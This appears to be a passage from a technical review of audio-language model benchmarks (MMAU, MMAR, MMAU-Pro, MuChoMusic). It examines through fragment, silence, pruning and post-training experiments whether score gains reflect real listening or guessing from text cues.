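Foo and colleagues also checked whether a model could answer the audio-needed questions, which it gets right only with the recording, from a single fragment. They call a question cross-segment if the model got it wrong with every fragment. These questions made up 4.2% of the audio-needed questions on MMAU, 3.0% on MMAR and 4.0% on MMAU-Pro.

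These figures are percentages of the audio-needed questions, although Foo and colleagues apply them to "items" in general in their conclusion. On MMAU, 29.1% of all questions were audio-needed, and 4.2% of those is about 1.2% of the benchmark. The same calculation gives about 0.9% for both MMAR and MMAU-Pro. Across the three benchmarks, between a fifth and a third of the questions needed audio, and about one in a hundred seemed to need more than one fragment of it.

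That last figure is probably too low, because the model gets several chances to be right by luck. If it guesses independently among four options, it will be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Foo and colleagues don't say whether they counted only the five-way split or pooled the fragments from all the splits, which would give 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 tries. The choice matters a great deal:

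| Fragments tried | Chance of at least one lucky answer | Most that could need the whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 5–7% of audio-needed questions |
| 5 | 76% | 13–18% |
| 14 | 98% | no limit |

Assuming all guesses are independent, the last column shows how many audio-needed questions could require the whole recording and still produce the reported 3.0–4.2%. With 14 tries, even if every audio-needed question required the whole recording, only about 2% would appear as cross-segment.

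A model's guesses are not independent, which makes the problem smaller. A question counts as audio-needed only if the model's blind answer was wrong. If the model repeats that wrong answer whenever a fragment contains nothing useful, it never gets the question right by luck. But uninformative audio does change some answers, as the tests with silence showed, so the true correction is between zero and the figures in the table. Playing the model fragments of unrelated recordings would help to estimate the correction, since any right answers beyond the blind ones would come from luck. Foo and colleagues report no such control.

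A model can also answer correctly from a fragment that lacks the evidence needed to answer. Suppose a door slams and then a dog barks, and the question is which sound comes first. A model that gets only the opening fragment, which contains the door slam, will answer "the door". The question then counts as solvable from a fragment, even though the model had no evidence about the order.

The count leaves out some of the hardest questions too. A question counts as cross-segment only if the model answers it correctly with the whole recording. If models fail a question about order or counting even then, it is classed as unsolvable, however much of the recording it requires. There are signs of this on MMAU-Pro, where Kumar and colleagues found that the three weakest skills of Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were quantitative reasoning (including counting), the timing of events,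 and turn-taking in speech. The figure of about 1% therefore covers only questions the models can answer, and the share of all benchmark questions that require more than one segment may be higher.

Some errors have the opposite effect. A cut through the middle of a word can make both fragments useless, and a model that guessed correctly with the whole recording may fail on every fragment. But these errors are unlikely to cancel out the effect of giving the model up to 14 tries.

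### When a short cue is enough

A model can legitimately answer from a short cue if the question is only which animal is barking. But it needs evidence from more than one moment to count the barks, tell whether the dog barked before or after the door slammed, notice that a speaker grows angrier, or follow how people in a long meeting change their minds.

Short clips allow few such questions. According to Kumar and colleagues, the average recording lasts 7.0 seconds in MMSU, 10.1 in MMAU and 19.4 in MMAR. In MMAU-Pro the average is 124 seconds, though many recordings are much shorter. The same fraction of a recording therefore lasts much longer on some benchmarks than on others. A fifth of the average MMAU clip is two seconds, but a fifth of a 124-second recording is about 25 seconds, longer than the average MMAR clip. High retention on MMAU-Pro could mean that 25 seconds of audio are enough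 to answer, which is a weaker criticism of a benchmark than two seconds being enough.

*STAR-Bench* (2025), which tests reasoning about time and space in sound, includes a table that marks MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro as lacking deep reasoning about time. The comparison helps justify the new benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but the fragment results are consistent with it.

### Questions about timing

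Even a question about a short clip can require a model to attend to more than one moment. *Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Benchmark Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning* (2025) includes questions on the order, start, end and duration of sounds in ten-second clips. To give a duration, a model has to detect when the sound starts and when it stops.

*Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on these questions, first alone and then with a tool that lists when each sound starts and stops. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 71.3% with the tool. It rose by 32 points on duration questions and 29 on start and end times, but only slightly on counting and on order, where the model already did fairly well. Without the tool, the model seems to have been able to track the order of sounds but not when they occurred.

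In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,657 four-option questions that ask which sound starts first, ends last or lasts longest. They used the time-labelled recordings of TACOS and kept only questions where at least a second separated the right answer from the runner-up. They tested models with silence, with the recording, and with a general caption that gives no times. The table averages their results over the three tasks.

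| Model | Silence | Recording | Caption only | Recording and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.0% | 58.4% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 24.1% | 52.2% | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 24.0% | 59.2% | 57.6% | 66.3% |

The models score at chance with silence, so the questions and options alone reveal almost nothing about the answers. Yet two of the three models did better with a caption than with the recording. A caption without times can still help because people often describe sounds in the order they occur. It can also help a model rule out options, because when a clip had too few sounds to fill them, Kulkarni and colleagues added sounds from other categories, which the caption may not mention. A model given the recording could rule out the same options by recognising which sounds are present, so part of the 58% may reflect recognition rather than timing.

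Kulkarni and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio, but on all three tasks its scores with silence matched its scores with the recordings to two decimal places. Adding the recording to the caption didn't change its scores either. Since even silence usually changes some answers, the most likely explanation is that the recordings never reached the model.

Models make larger timing errors on longer recordings. *Not in Sync* (2025) asked models when a sound starts and found that one, Aero-1-Audio, was off by 25 seconds in the longest recordings.

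### Recordings of up to three hours

Newer benchmarks use much longer recordings, but length alone doesn't require a model to use more than one part of the recording. The answer to a question about an hour-long interview may still depend on a single sentence.

*MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 5,038 open-ended questions in 16 languages about recordings of 20 minutes to three hours. All ten models tested did best on the questions labelled "long-range". Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85.3% on these and 66.7% on questions about timing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% and 39.6%. The label is misleading, because a question about speech qualifies if its evidence either starts at least ten minutes into the recording or is spread over at least ten minutes, so a single fact mentioned late is enough. These scores show that models can find a fact in a long recording, but not that they can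 connect distant parts of it.

Yang and colleagues test the order of events separately from their clock time. A correct clock-time answer must name the right event and place it within three seconds. Average accuracy across both kinds of timing question fell from 44% to 23% as the evidence moved from the first ten minutes into the second hour, while accuracy on long-range questions stayed between 64% and 70%.

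In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 LALMs on recordings lasting from ten minutes to 2.7 hours. They also gave the four-option questions to a text-only model, GPT-5.4, with different amounts of text.

| System | 10–30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, question and options only | 41.1% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | 64.8% | 60.7% | 53.4% |
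| GPT-5.4, detailed caption | 83.2% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, recording | 79.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, recording | 76.7% | 74.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, recording | 53.9% | 54.4% | 46.2% |

The blind score of about 41% shows that using long recordings doesn't remove clues from the text. Phi-4-Multimodal and both Voxtral models averaged less than that even with the recordings. The transcript and caption scores also fall with length, so part of the difficulty is finding a fact in a large amount of material, whatever its form. Open models are also limited to the first 30 to 80 minutes of a recording.

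Huang and colleagues then edited the recordings, for instance by inserting a sound at known points. They asked three linked questions about each edited recording: how often the sound occurs and where a particular occurrence is; what the speakers are discussing at that point; and how that discussion relates to the rest of the recording. A model gets credit only for answers before its first mistake. Guessing scores 10.9%, and the best model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, scored 29.0%. Models that had failed to locate the sound answered the second question correctly almost as often as models that had located it, so apparently that question often didn't depend on the first, although it was meant to.

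*VoiceGiraffe* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions about recordings that average 55 minutes, and 500 of them require evidence from two to four separate segments. Half of these 500 ask about causes, and half require tracking an event, such as counting how often it happens. Given the whole recordings, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 77.2% on causes and 59.6% on tracking. Human listeners did better on tracking (61.1%) than on causes (52.2%).

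Ye and colleagues conclude that models reason well about prominent evidence but remember scattered events poorly. The questions about causes may also be easier to guess or better suited to language models. Gemini 3.0 wrote them from captions, and people agreed with the answer key only about half the time. When two text models read the same captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did far better than GPT-5.2 on the questions that need several segments. With captions from the small model MiniCPM-o-4.5, it scored 78% and GPT-5.2 scored 49%. Some of that gap could exist because a Gemini model also wrote the questions. The tracking scores are therefore better evidence of how well models listen to long recordings.

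"Long audio" means different things in other benchmarks. *ChronosAudio* (2026) has 36,000 items on synthetic speech lasting 30 seconds to 20 minutes, so a transcript should contain nearly everything. *BLAB* (2025) tests models on the total duration of events, such as all the laughter in a comedy special, in recordings that average 53 minutes. A model can't work out that total from a single fragment unless the fragment contains all the laughter.

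### Throwing away most of the audio

Research on making models faster provides similar evidence. An audio encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into about 750 vectors, called audio tokens, and pruning methods discard most of them before or while the language model processes them.

In *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models*, Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues (2025) divided each recording's tokens into ten time segments and kept the tokens in each segment that the encoder weighted most heavily. The table gives Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on MMAU.

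| Tokens kept | Everyday sounds | Music | Speech | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 74% | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 78% | 74% | 65% | 73% |
| 25% | 78% | 74% | 57% | 70% |
| 10% | 77% | 73% | 50% | 67% |

As in the fragment test, accuracy falls on speech questions and hardly changes on music questions. But a model with 10% of the tokens has received information from more than 10% of the recording, because the encoder processes the sound before the pruning and each remaining token can carry information about the sound around it. In Foo and colleagues' test, Audio Flamingo 3 also scored 60.9% on MMAU without any audio, so pruning can do little to lower its score.

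The same caution applies to *AudioTETRIS* (2026), which reports that under heavy compression Qwen2-Audio stayed within two points of its full MMAU score, while its transcription word error rate rose from 4.6% to 8.5%. The full score was 42.2%, and Foo and colleagues measured 38.3% for the same model without audio, so two points could be about half of what the recordings contributed. This comparison is rough because the two teams' setups differ.

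In *AudioScorer*, Farag and Yang (2026) trained a small model to choose the tokens most relevant to each question. With 10% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 48.51% on MMAU-Pro, against 48.57% with all of them. Text clues alone can't explain that score, because the same model scored only 31.3% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise. On a separate set of long recordings, however, pruning reduced the model's word accuracy in transcription from 97.7% to 31.3%. Pruning therefore removed much of the detail needed for transcription but barely changed the MMAU-Pro score. Here too the model had some access to the discarded tokens, since the first two layers of the language model process every token.

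In *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, Ivry (2026) removed parts of each recording before it reached the encoder, dividing it into one-second chunks and keeping an evenly spaced share of them. The questions came from the part of AudioMCQ that He and colleagues had classed as depending strongly on the audio. With 10% of the chunks, Qwen2-Audio lost 24 points and MiniCPM-o-4.5 lost 10. On speech, they lost 30 and 14 points, respectively. Even with 80% of the chunks, Qwen2-Audio lost about 4.5 points.

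These losses are much larger than those from pruning, probably both because the missing sound was actually removed and because the questions were harder to answer without listening. They also show that losses are not always as small as those on MMAU and MMAU-Pro. Average scores can also hide large losses on particular skills. When Ivry compressed the MMSU recordings with EnCodec, which lowers sound quality but keeps the full duration, Qwen2-Audio's overall accuracy fell by 3 points, while its accuracy on recognising emotion fell by 25.

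## Do training gains come from better listening or better guessing?

Many of the highest scores on these benchmarks come from post-training, in which researchers train an existing model further. They either give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or reward its own answers (reinforcement learning). If the score rises, the model may be extracting more from the recordings, guessing better from the text, or following the answer format more reliably.

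### How rewards change a model

Much of this work uses a method called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. On a multiple-choice question it works like this:

1. The model receives the recording, the question and the options, and writes several answers, often four or eight. Random sampling makes the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Some versions add a small reward for the right layout.
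3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.) If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

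None of these steps depends on how the model reached its answer. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful analysis of the sound. Training therefore favours whatever method is right most often. Suppose a model can identify instruments in noisy recordings 40% of the time, but can also rule out two of the four options from the wording and guess between the others, which works 50% of the time. GRPO will tend to strengthen the guessing. If the wording contains no clues, guessing works only 25% of the time and listening gets more reward.

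### Training without recordings

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio, with and without recordings. They trained on AVQA, which contains human-written questions about the sound and pictures of video clips, and ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions that involve no audio. They tested each model on the original version of MMAU test-mini. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

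| Model | Training | Tested with audio | Tested without audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA with recordings | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA, text only | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Science questions | 68.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA with recordings | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 |
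| Qwen2-Audio | Science questions | 60.2 | 42.2 |

Training on science questions raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy to 68.2%, almost as high as the 68.6% it reached after training on audio questions. Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves reasoning about text, and that it helped Qwen2-Audio more because that model started out worse at such reasoning.

Some of Qwen2-Audio's improvement may come from learning to name an option rather than from better reasoning. The untrained model scored 30.5% without audio, well below the 38.3% that Foo and colleagues measured for the same model when they used a language model to interpret unclear replies. If the untrained model often failed to name an option, learning to do so would raise its score without audio a lot. Qwen2.5-Omni's gains are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and training on the AVQA text without the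 recordings didn't help it at all.

Training on questions that ChatGPT wrote from audio captions gave Qwen2.5-Omni its largest gain, raising its score to 71.3%. The blind tests don't include that model, so we don't know how much of its gain depends on the recordings.

### Gains that remain in silence

Hua-Hsuan Chen, Xuanjun Chen and colleagues examined the question more thoroughly in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* They define two quantities:

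- Audio gain: the rise in accuracy after post-training when the model has the recordings.
- Silence gain: the rise in accuracy after post-training when silence of the same length replaces the recordings, both before and after training.

If training improved only listening, the silence gain would be close to zero.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 10,446 multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds, solo instruments and conversations. They compared four training methods and repeated the training with silence in place of every recording. GRPO gave some of the largest gains. The table shows GRPO's results in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

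| Model and benchmark | Audio gain | Silence gain | Audio gain after training on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAU | 14.8 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAR | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAU | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAR | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Post-training raised Qwen2-Audio's score on MMAU by 14.8 points with the recordings and 11.2 points without them. A version whose only training audio was silence still gained 7.6 points when tested on real audio. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training often teaches models to exploit text cues and answer patterns instead of improving their understanding of audio.

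Their data support a weaker conclusion. Better guessing helps only on questions that the model can't already answer from the recording, so the 11.2-point gain in silence in the first row overstates how much guessing added to the score with audio, and the remaining 3.6 points understate how much listening added. If a model gets the answer from the recording on a share *h* of the questions, and on the rest has the same accuracy *g* as in silence, its total accuracy is *h* + (1 − *h*)*g*. Before training, Qwen2-Audio scored 45.2% with audio and about 29% in silence, so *h* is about 23%. After training it scored 60.0% and about 40%, so *h* is about 33%. If only the guessing had improved, its score with audio would have risen by about nine points, not 14.8.

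The formula is crude, since a model may improve at both listening and guessing on the same questions. It also counts better format-following as better listening. Before training, 17.2% of Qwen2-Audio's replies on MMAU matched none of the options, compared with 7.6% after GRPO. Among the replies that did name an option, accuracy rose from 55% to 65%. If that accuracy had stayed at 55%, naming an option more often would still have raised the model's score by about five points. So roughly a third of the audio gain could come from learning the format rather than from better listening or better use of clues in the text. Format learning probably adds to the silence gain as well.

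Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is a better test because only 0.4% of its replies on MMAU were invalid before post-training. Chen and colleagues tested two versions that other teams had post-trained with GRPO on AVQA. One, Ke-Omni-R, gained 4.5 points on MMAU with audio and 1.6 with silence in place of the audio. The other, from *Omni-R1*, gained 4.2 and 1.5. Both gains with silence are only about a third of the gains with audio, although Chen and colleagues write that most of the improvement in published models persists under silence.

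The *Omni-R1* result also weakens that paper's conclusion. In the 2025 tests, the same trained model gained 2.7 points with audio and 2.4 without. The scores in the later test match those Rouditchenko and colleagues report for the revised MMAU, so the revision may have made the benchmark better at detecting improved use of the audio. The two teams also withheld the audio in different ways.

### Which answers did training correct?

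Chen and colleagues also retested questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, once with silence in place of the recording and once with the recording but without the answer options. For Qwen2-Audio after GRPO, they retested 122 such questions from MMAU.

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in silence | 5 | 48 | 53 |
| Wrong in silence | 7 | 62 | 69 |

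The paper treats only the seven corrections at the bottom left as ideal, because they needed the audio and didn't depend on the options. It describes the 62 next to them as cases where the audio was only a secondary cue for choosing an option.

But a model that uses a recording to choose between four options is doing what a multiple-choice test requires. Someone may be able to pick a tune's title from a list of four without being able to name it unprompted. Altogether, 69 of the 122 corrections (57%) disappeared when silence replaced the audio, so the audio seems to have mattered for more than half of them. On MMAR, the figure was 51 of 95.

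Some of the 69 may reflect instability, since Li and colleagues found that silence can change an answer even when the question has nothing to do with sound. The 122 can't be all the corrections, because a gain of 14.8 points on 1,000 questions requires at least 148. The tracing leaves out questions that the untrained model got right in silence or without options.

One MMAU question shows what a shortcut can look like in a model trained with GRPO. The model hears ten seconds of whistling and has to choose between four nursery rhymes. Before training, it chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down". After GRPO, it chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb", which is correct and would count on the benchmark as an improvement in recognising melodies. But the trained model gave the same answer when the recording was replaced with silence, and without the options it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

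Chen and colleagues then worded the question in six different ways, without answer options. Whenever the question mentioned a nursery rhyme or a children's song, the trained model answered "Twinkle, Twinkle", whether the audio was the whistling or silence. It never gave that answer when the question mentioned neither. The untrained model usually, but not always, gave the same answer, so training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

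The example is good evidence that the model didn't recognise this tune. It doesn't explain why the model chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from the list, since its usual answer was a different song. The model may have been lucky, as a random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

### What happens without the options

Removing the options from all the test questions nearly eliminated the gains. Qwen2-Audio's gain on MMAU after GRPO fell from 14.8 points to 2.3 with audio, and from 11.2 to 0.8 with silence. One possible reason is that the model was trained on multiple-choice questions but tested in a different format. Chen and colleagues tested this by also removing the options from the training questions, but the gain with audio was still only 2.0 points.

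This is their strongest evidence that the gains depend on the options. How much it shows about listening depends on how well the open-ended test measures listening. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged each reply against a single reference answer, without access to the recording. It was instructed to accept synonyms and more specific answers but reject anything broader than the reference.

Such rules are reasonable, but they are strict for questions written as multiple choice. For one training question, about the kind of environment a child is in, the reference answer is "Quiet indoor room". A model that answered "indoors" would be right about the recording, but the judge should reject the answer as too broad. The original options include a park and a busy street, so knowing that the child is indoors would rule out two of the three wrong answers.

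The scores suggest that the open-ended test is not sensitive enough. On multiple-choice MMAU, the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 63.1% and Qwen2-Audio 45.2%. Without options, both scored 27.1%. Either the whole 18-point difference comes from how the models handle options, or the open-ended version misses some real differences in listening. If it misses those, it could also miss improvements from training. A judge that accepted any answer consistent with the recording would make the test fairer.

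### Training on questions that need the recording

If models learn shortcuts because the training questions allow them, choosing better questions should help. He et al. tried this with their AudioMCQ questions. They classed a question as weakly audio-dependent if at least two of three models could answer it with the audio silenced, and as strongly audio-dependent otherwise. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni in two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with different questions in each.

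| Training | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Fine-tuning only, all questions | 75.2% | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| GRPO only, all questions | 78.1% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Mixed questions, then mixed | 74.2% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Weakly dependent, then strongly dependent | 78.2% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| Mixed, then strongly dependent | 76.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Using strongly dependent questions for the GRPO stage gave better results than using mixed ones on all three benchmarks. The best questions for the first stage varied by benchmark. On MMAU, starting with weakly dependent questions worked best, which He and colleagues attribute to the fact that about half of MMAU's questions can be answered without the audio. But this recipe beat plain GRPO trained on all the questions by only 0.1 percentage points. The MMAU scores may also be slightly too high, because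 the team used an expanded copy of the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

The results on MMSU are better evidence of improved listening. Fan and colleagues report that before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 42.5% on MMSU's perception questions and 79.8% on its reasoning questions. After training on mixed and then strongly dependent questions, it scored 64.2% on perception and 79.8% on reasoning. All of the improvement was on questions about features of the sound, where general knowledge helps least.

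However, training can also improve guessing on perception questions. R1-AQA is a version of Qwen2-Audio that another team post-trained with GRPO. When given silence instead of the audio, it scored 42.0% on these questions, while Qwen2-Audio scored 30.1%. Testing the AudioMCQ model on MMSU with silence would help show whether its gains come from better listening or better guessing.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on the other two benchmarks, using the model trained on mixed and then strongly dependent questions. On MMAU it gained 5.0 points with audio and 6.4 with silence instead. On MMAR it gained 8.3 points with audio and 7.0 with silence. Training made the model much better at answering without audio, even though the final stage was designed to reward listening. The first stage probably contributed, since its mixed questions included many weakly dependent ones.

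By the formula above, better guessing alone would have raised the model's MMAU score with audio by about four of the five points it gained, which leaves little of the improvement for better listening to explain. The larger gain with silence doesn't mean that the model listens less than before.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, got a more encouraging result by leaving out the mixed stage. They fine-tuned two models on 19,480 strongly dependent questions, then tested them with the right recording, silence and a recording from another question. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how the average score in the silent and mismatched tests changed.

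| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Change | Change without the right recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | MMAR | 41.2% | 52.5% | +11.3 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | MMSU | 47.3% | 58.8% | +11.5 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | MMAU | 59.7% | 58.6% | −1.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAR | 53.7% | 65.7% | +11.9 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMSU | 54.1% | 64.9% | +10.9 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | 77.0% | 63.5% | −13.5 | −6.4 |

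On MMAR and MMSU, scores rose more than twice as much with the right recording as without it. Some of the improvement was therefore better guessing, but more than half of it depended on the audio. On MMAU, by contrast, Qwen2-Audio became better at guessing but no better with the recordings, and Qwen2.5-Omni became much worse. Cho and colleagues conclude that what the models learned didn't transfer to MMAU.

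They also looked for the change inside the models by blocking connections between parts of the input and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the connection from the audio to the answer options had a similar effect before and after training. Blocking the connection from the options to the final answer lowered the probability only a little before training but a great deal afterwards. This suggests that the models already extracted useful information from the sound, and that training mainly taught them to use it when choosing an answer. It would also explain why GPT-4o did better with Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's captions than Qwen2-Audio-Instruct did with the recordings.

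How much such training adds may depend on the starting model. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 3,000 questions filtered to require the audio. The best single model under 10 billion parameters, a fine-tuned version of MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking, scored 57.30%. Another team scored 57.03% with the same model and no fine-tuning, by combining its answers across different orders of the options. The teams used different prompts and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

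### Making the reward depend on the recording

*Audio-R1* (Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of puzzle made from cut-up recordings, rather than written facts about recordings. The model has to find exact copies of a clip, choose the segment that fills a gap, or put three shuffled segments in order. The text contains no clue to the answer, since an option such as "2, 3, 1" is as likely to be correct as any other.

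After GRPO training on these puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 58.2% to 62.6% on MMAR, from 73.4% to 77.2% on MMAU test-mini and from 55.1% to 58.7% on MMAU-Pro. The stronger Qwen3-Omni gained about two points on each. One of the largest gains on MMAU was 18 points on 56 temporal-reasoning questions, which fits the puzzles' practice in ordering segments.

The puzzles can't have taught the models which sounds are common or how writers phrase wrong options, but they could have taught more general habits, such as settling on one of the options. In *Omni-R1*, training on science questions without audio also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score. When Jeong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles, the model became better at ordering segments than with GRPO (71.4% against 59.7%), but gained only 1.5 points on the benchmarks instead of 4.0. So skill at the puzzles can't be the only source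 of the benchmark gains.

Another approach is to change the reward. In *AudioRSI*, a copy of the model acts as a critic. It receives the recording, compares pairs of answers and gives extra reward to those with better reasoning. The critic should be able to reject an explanation that mentions a sound the recording doesn't contain. On MMAU, this version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for Ke-Omni-R, which was trained on the same questions without the critic. On MMSU, it scored higher than Ke-Omni-R on reasoning (80.5% against 78.1%) but slightly lower on perception (45.6% against 47.1%). The new reward may have improved the model's reasoning more than its listening.

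*ATTEST* (2026) describes a more direct penalty for guessing, applied to models that list the events in long recordings. The model describes both the real recording and a corrupted copy that lacks the events. It loses reward if the two descriptions are similar, because the similarity suggests that it is listing what usually happens.

Research on images shows that models can improve without seeing the pictures during training, but how much they improve depends on the training task. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train vision-language models on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a plain grey picture. When tested with the real diagrams, the models showed 52% of the gain from training with the real diagrams at 3 billion parameters and 78% at 7 billion. Format learning doesn't fully explain this, since the smaller model made about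 half of the usual gain even on questions where it had given a readable answer before training. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that gains from training without the images shrink as researchers delete text from the training questions.

But when Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, nearly all of the smaller model's gain disappeared. Training without pictures had taught it something that helped little unless the test included the diagrams. The same may be true of models trained on silence, so Qwen2-Audio's gain of 7.6 points doesn't show that it ignored the recordings in the test.

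Ye and colleagues then made a task that can't be solved from the text. The model sees a plot of labelled points and must, for example, give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. With the same training method, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any it had trained on. Training with grey pictures instead of plots produced almost none of this improvement. When the researchers kept the plots but added a caption that answered the training question, the gain fell by nearly two thirds.

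## Can better wrong answers force a model to listen?

Repairing a benchmark by changing its wrong answers takes little work, because the recordings, questions and correct answers can stay the same. Zang and colleagues did this to MuChoMusic with a method they call RUListening, and named the repaired benchmark RUL-MuChoMusic.

MuChoMusic needed the repair, since eight of the 11 text-only models scored above 50% on it and the best reached 56.4%. Qwen-Audio, the best audio model that Weck and colleagues had tested, scored 51.4% with the recordings. Llama 3 8B, one of the text-only models, did better than OpenMU, a music LALM built from it. The conditions weren't equal, because Zang and colleagues told the text-only models to think step by step and took the LALMs' scores from earlier papers. But they got lower scores when they tried to reproduce those results, so the published figures, if anything,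 overstate the LALMs' accuracy. When noise replaced the music, OpenMU stopped giving usable answers. Of the other three LALMs, two lost accuracy but stayed far above chance, and one improved.

### The perceptual index

To choose better distractors, Zang and colleagues needed a measure of how badly a question misleads a model that can't hear. Their perceptual index is the share of a text-only model's probability that falls on the wrong options:

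PI = *p*(*D* | *q*) / *p*(*Y* | *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *D* the set of distractors and *Y* the set of all options. If the model assigns 40% probability to the correct answer and 60% to the distractors combined, the index is 0.6. The index is 0 when all the probability is on the correct answer and 1 when it is all on the distractors. If the model assigns equal probability to four options, the index is 0.75.

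One might expect 0.75 to be the target, but Zang and colleagues aimed as high as possible. They preferred a text-only model that is confidently wrong to one that is undecided, because the music then has the most to correct. The procedure has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 receives the question, the correct answer and the caption of the recording, and writes wrong answers that are plausible, clearly different from the correct one and similar in style. After several rounds and the removal of duplicates, most questions have at least 48 candidates.
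2. A program draws three candidates at random, mixes them with the correct answer and asks Qwen 2.5 7B for the most likely option. The probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next word show how attractive it finds each option.
3. The program keeps the most attractive of the three candidates, and repeats the process until four distractors remain.
4. In the test itself, each model answers every question four times, each time with a different distractor left out, so it always sees four options.

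On a genre question with the answer "Pop rock/soft rock", Qwen2-Audio was right all four times, Qwen-Audio twice and Audio Flamingo 2 once, so testing each model only once could have made any of the three look competent.

### Before and after

Zang and colleagues list the questions whose index rose or fell the most. The table shows four of them, with the probability that Qwen 2.5 7B gave the correct answer (one minus the index).

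| Subject of the question | Correct answer | Original distractors | New distractors | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic foundation | Quick drumming rhythm | Vocal harmonies; soulful melody; lyrical depth | Walking bass line; bass drum quarter notes; tambourine shuffle; percussive bass line | 95% → 3% |
| Two instruments that carry the melody | String section and bansuri flute | Drums and male voice; a remark about tempo; a remark about Hindi films | Bansuri flute and male voice, harmonium, mid-register voice or sarangi | 96% → 8% |
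| String instrument most likely used | Sitar | Violin; atmospheric; accordion | Sarod; tar; tambura; surbahar | 39% → 58% |
| Sound of the synths | Early 2010s | Saw-tooth waves; modern synth sounds; nostalgic 8-bit sounds | Mid 2010s; late 2010s; mid 2000s; early 2000s | 7% → 43% |

Across the benchmark, the mean index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, an increase of 0.434, although the paper's text gives 0.338. The text-only models' accuracy fell to near chance. A question's index correlated at −0.74 with how often the 11 text-only models answered it correctly, so the distractors that drew wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 7B mostly did the same with the others. For the LALMs, which received the music, the correlation was only −0.33.

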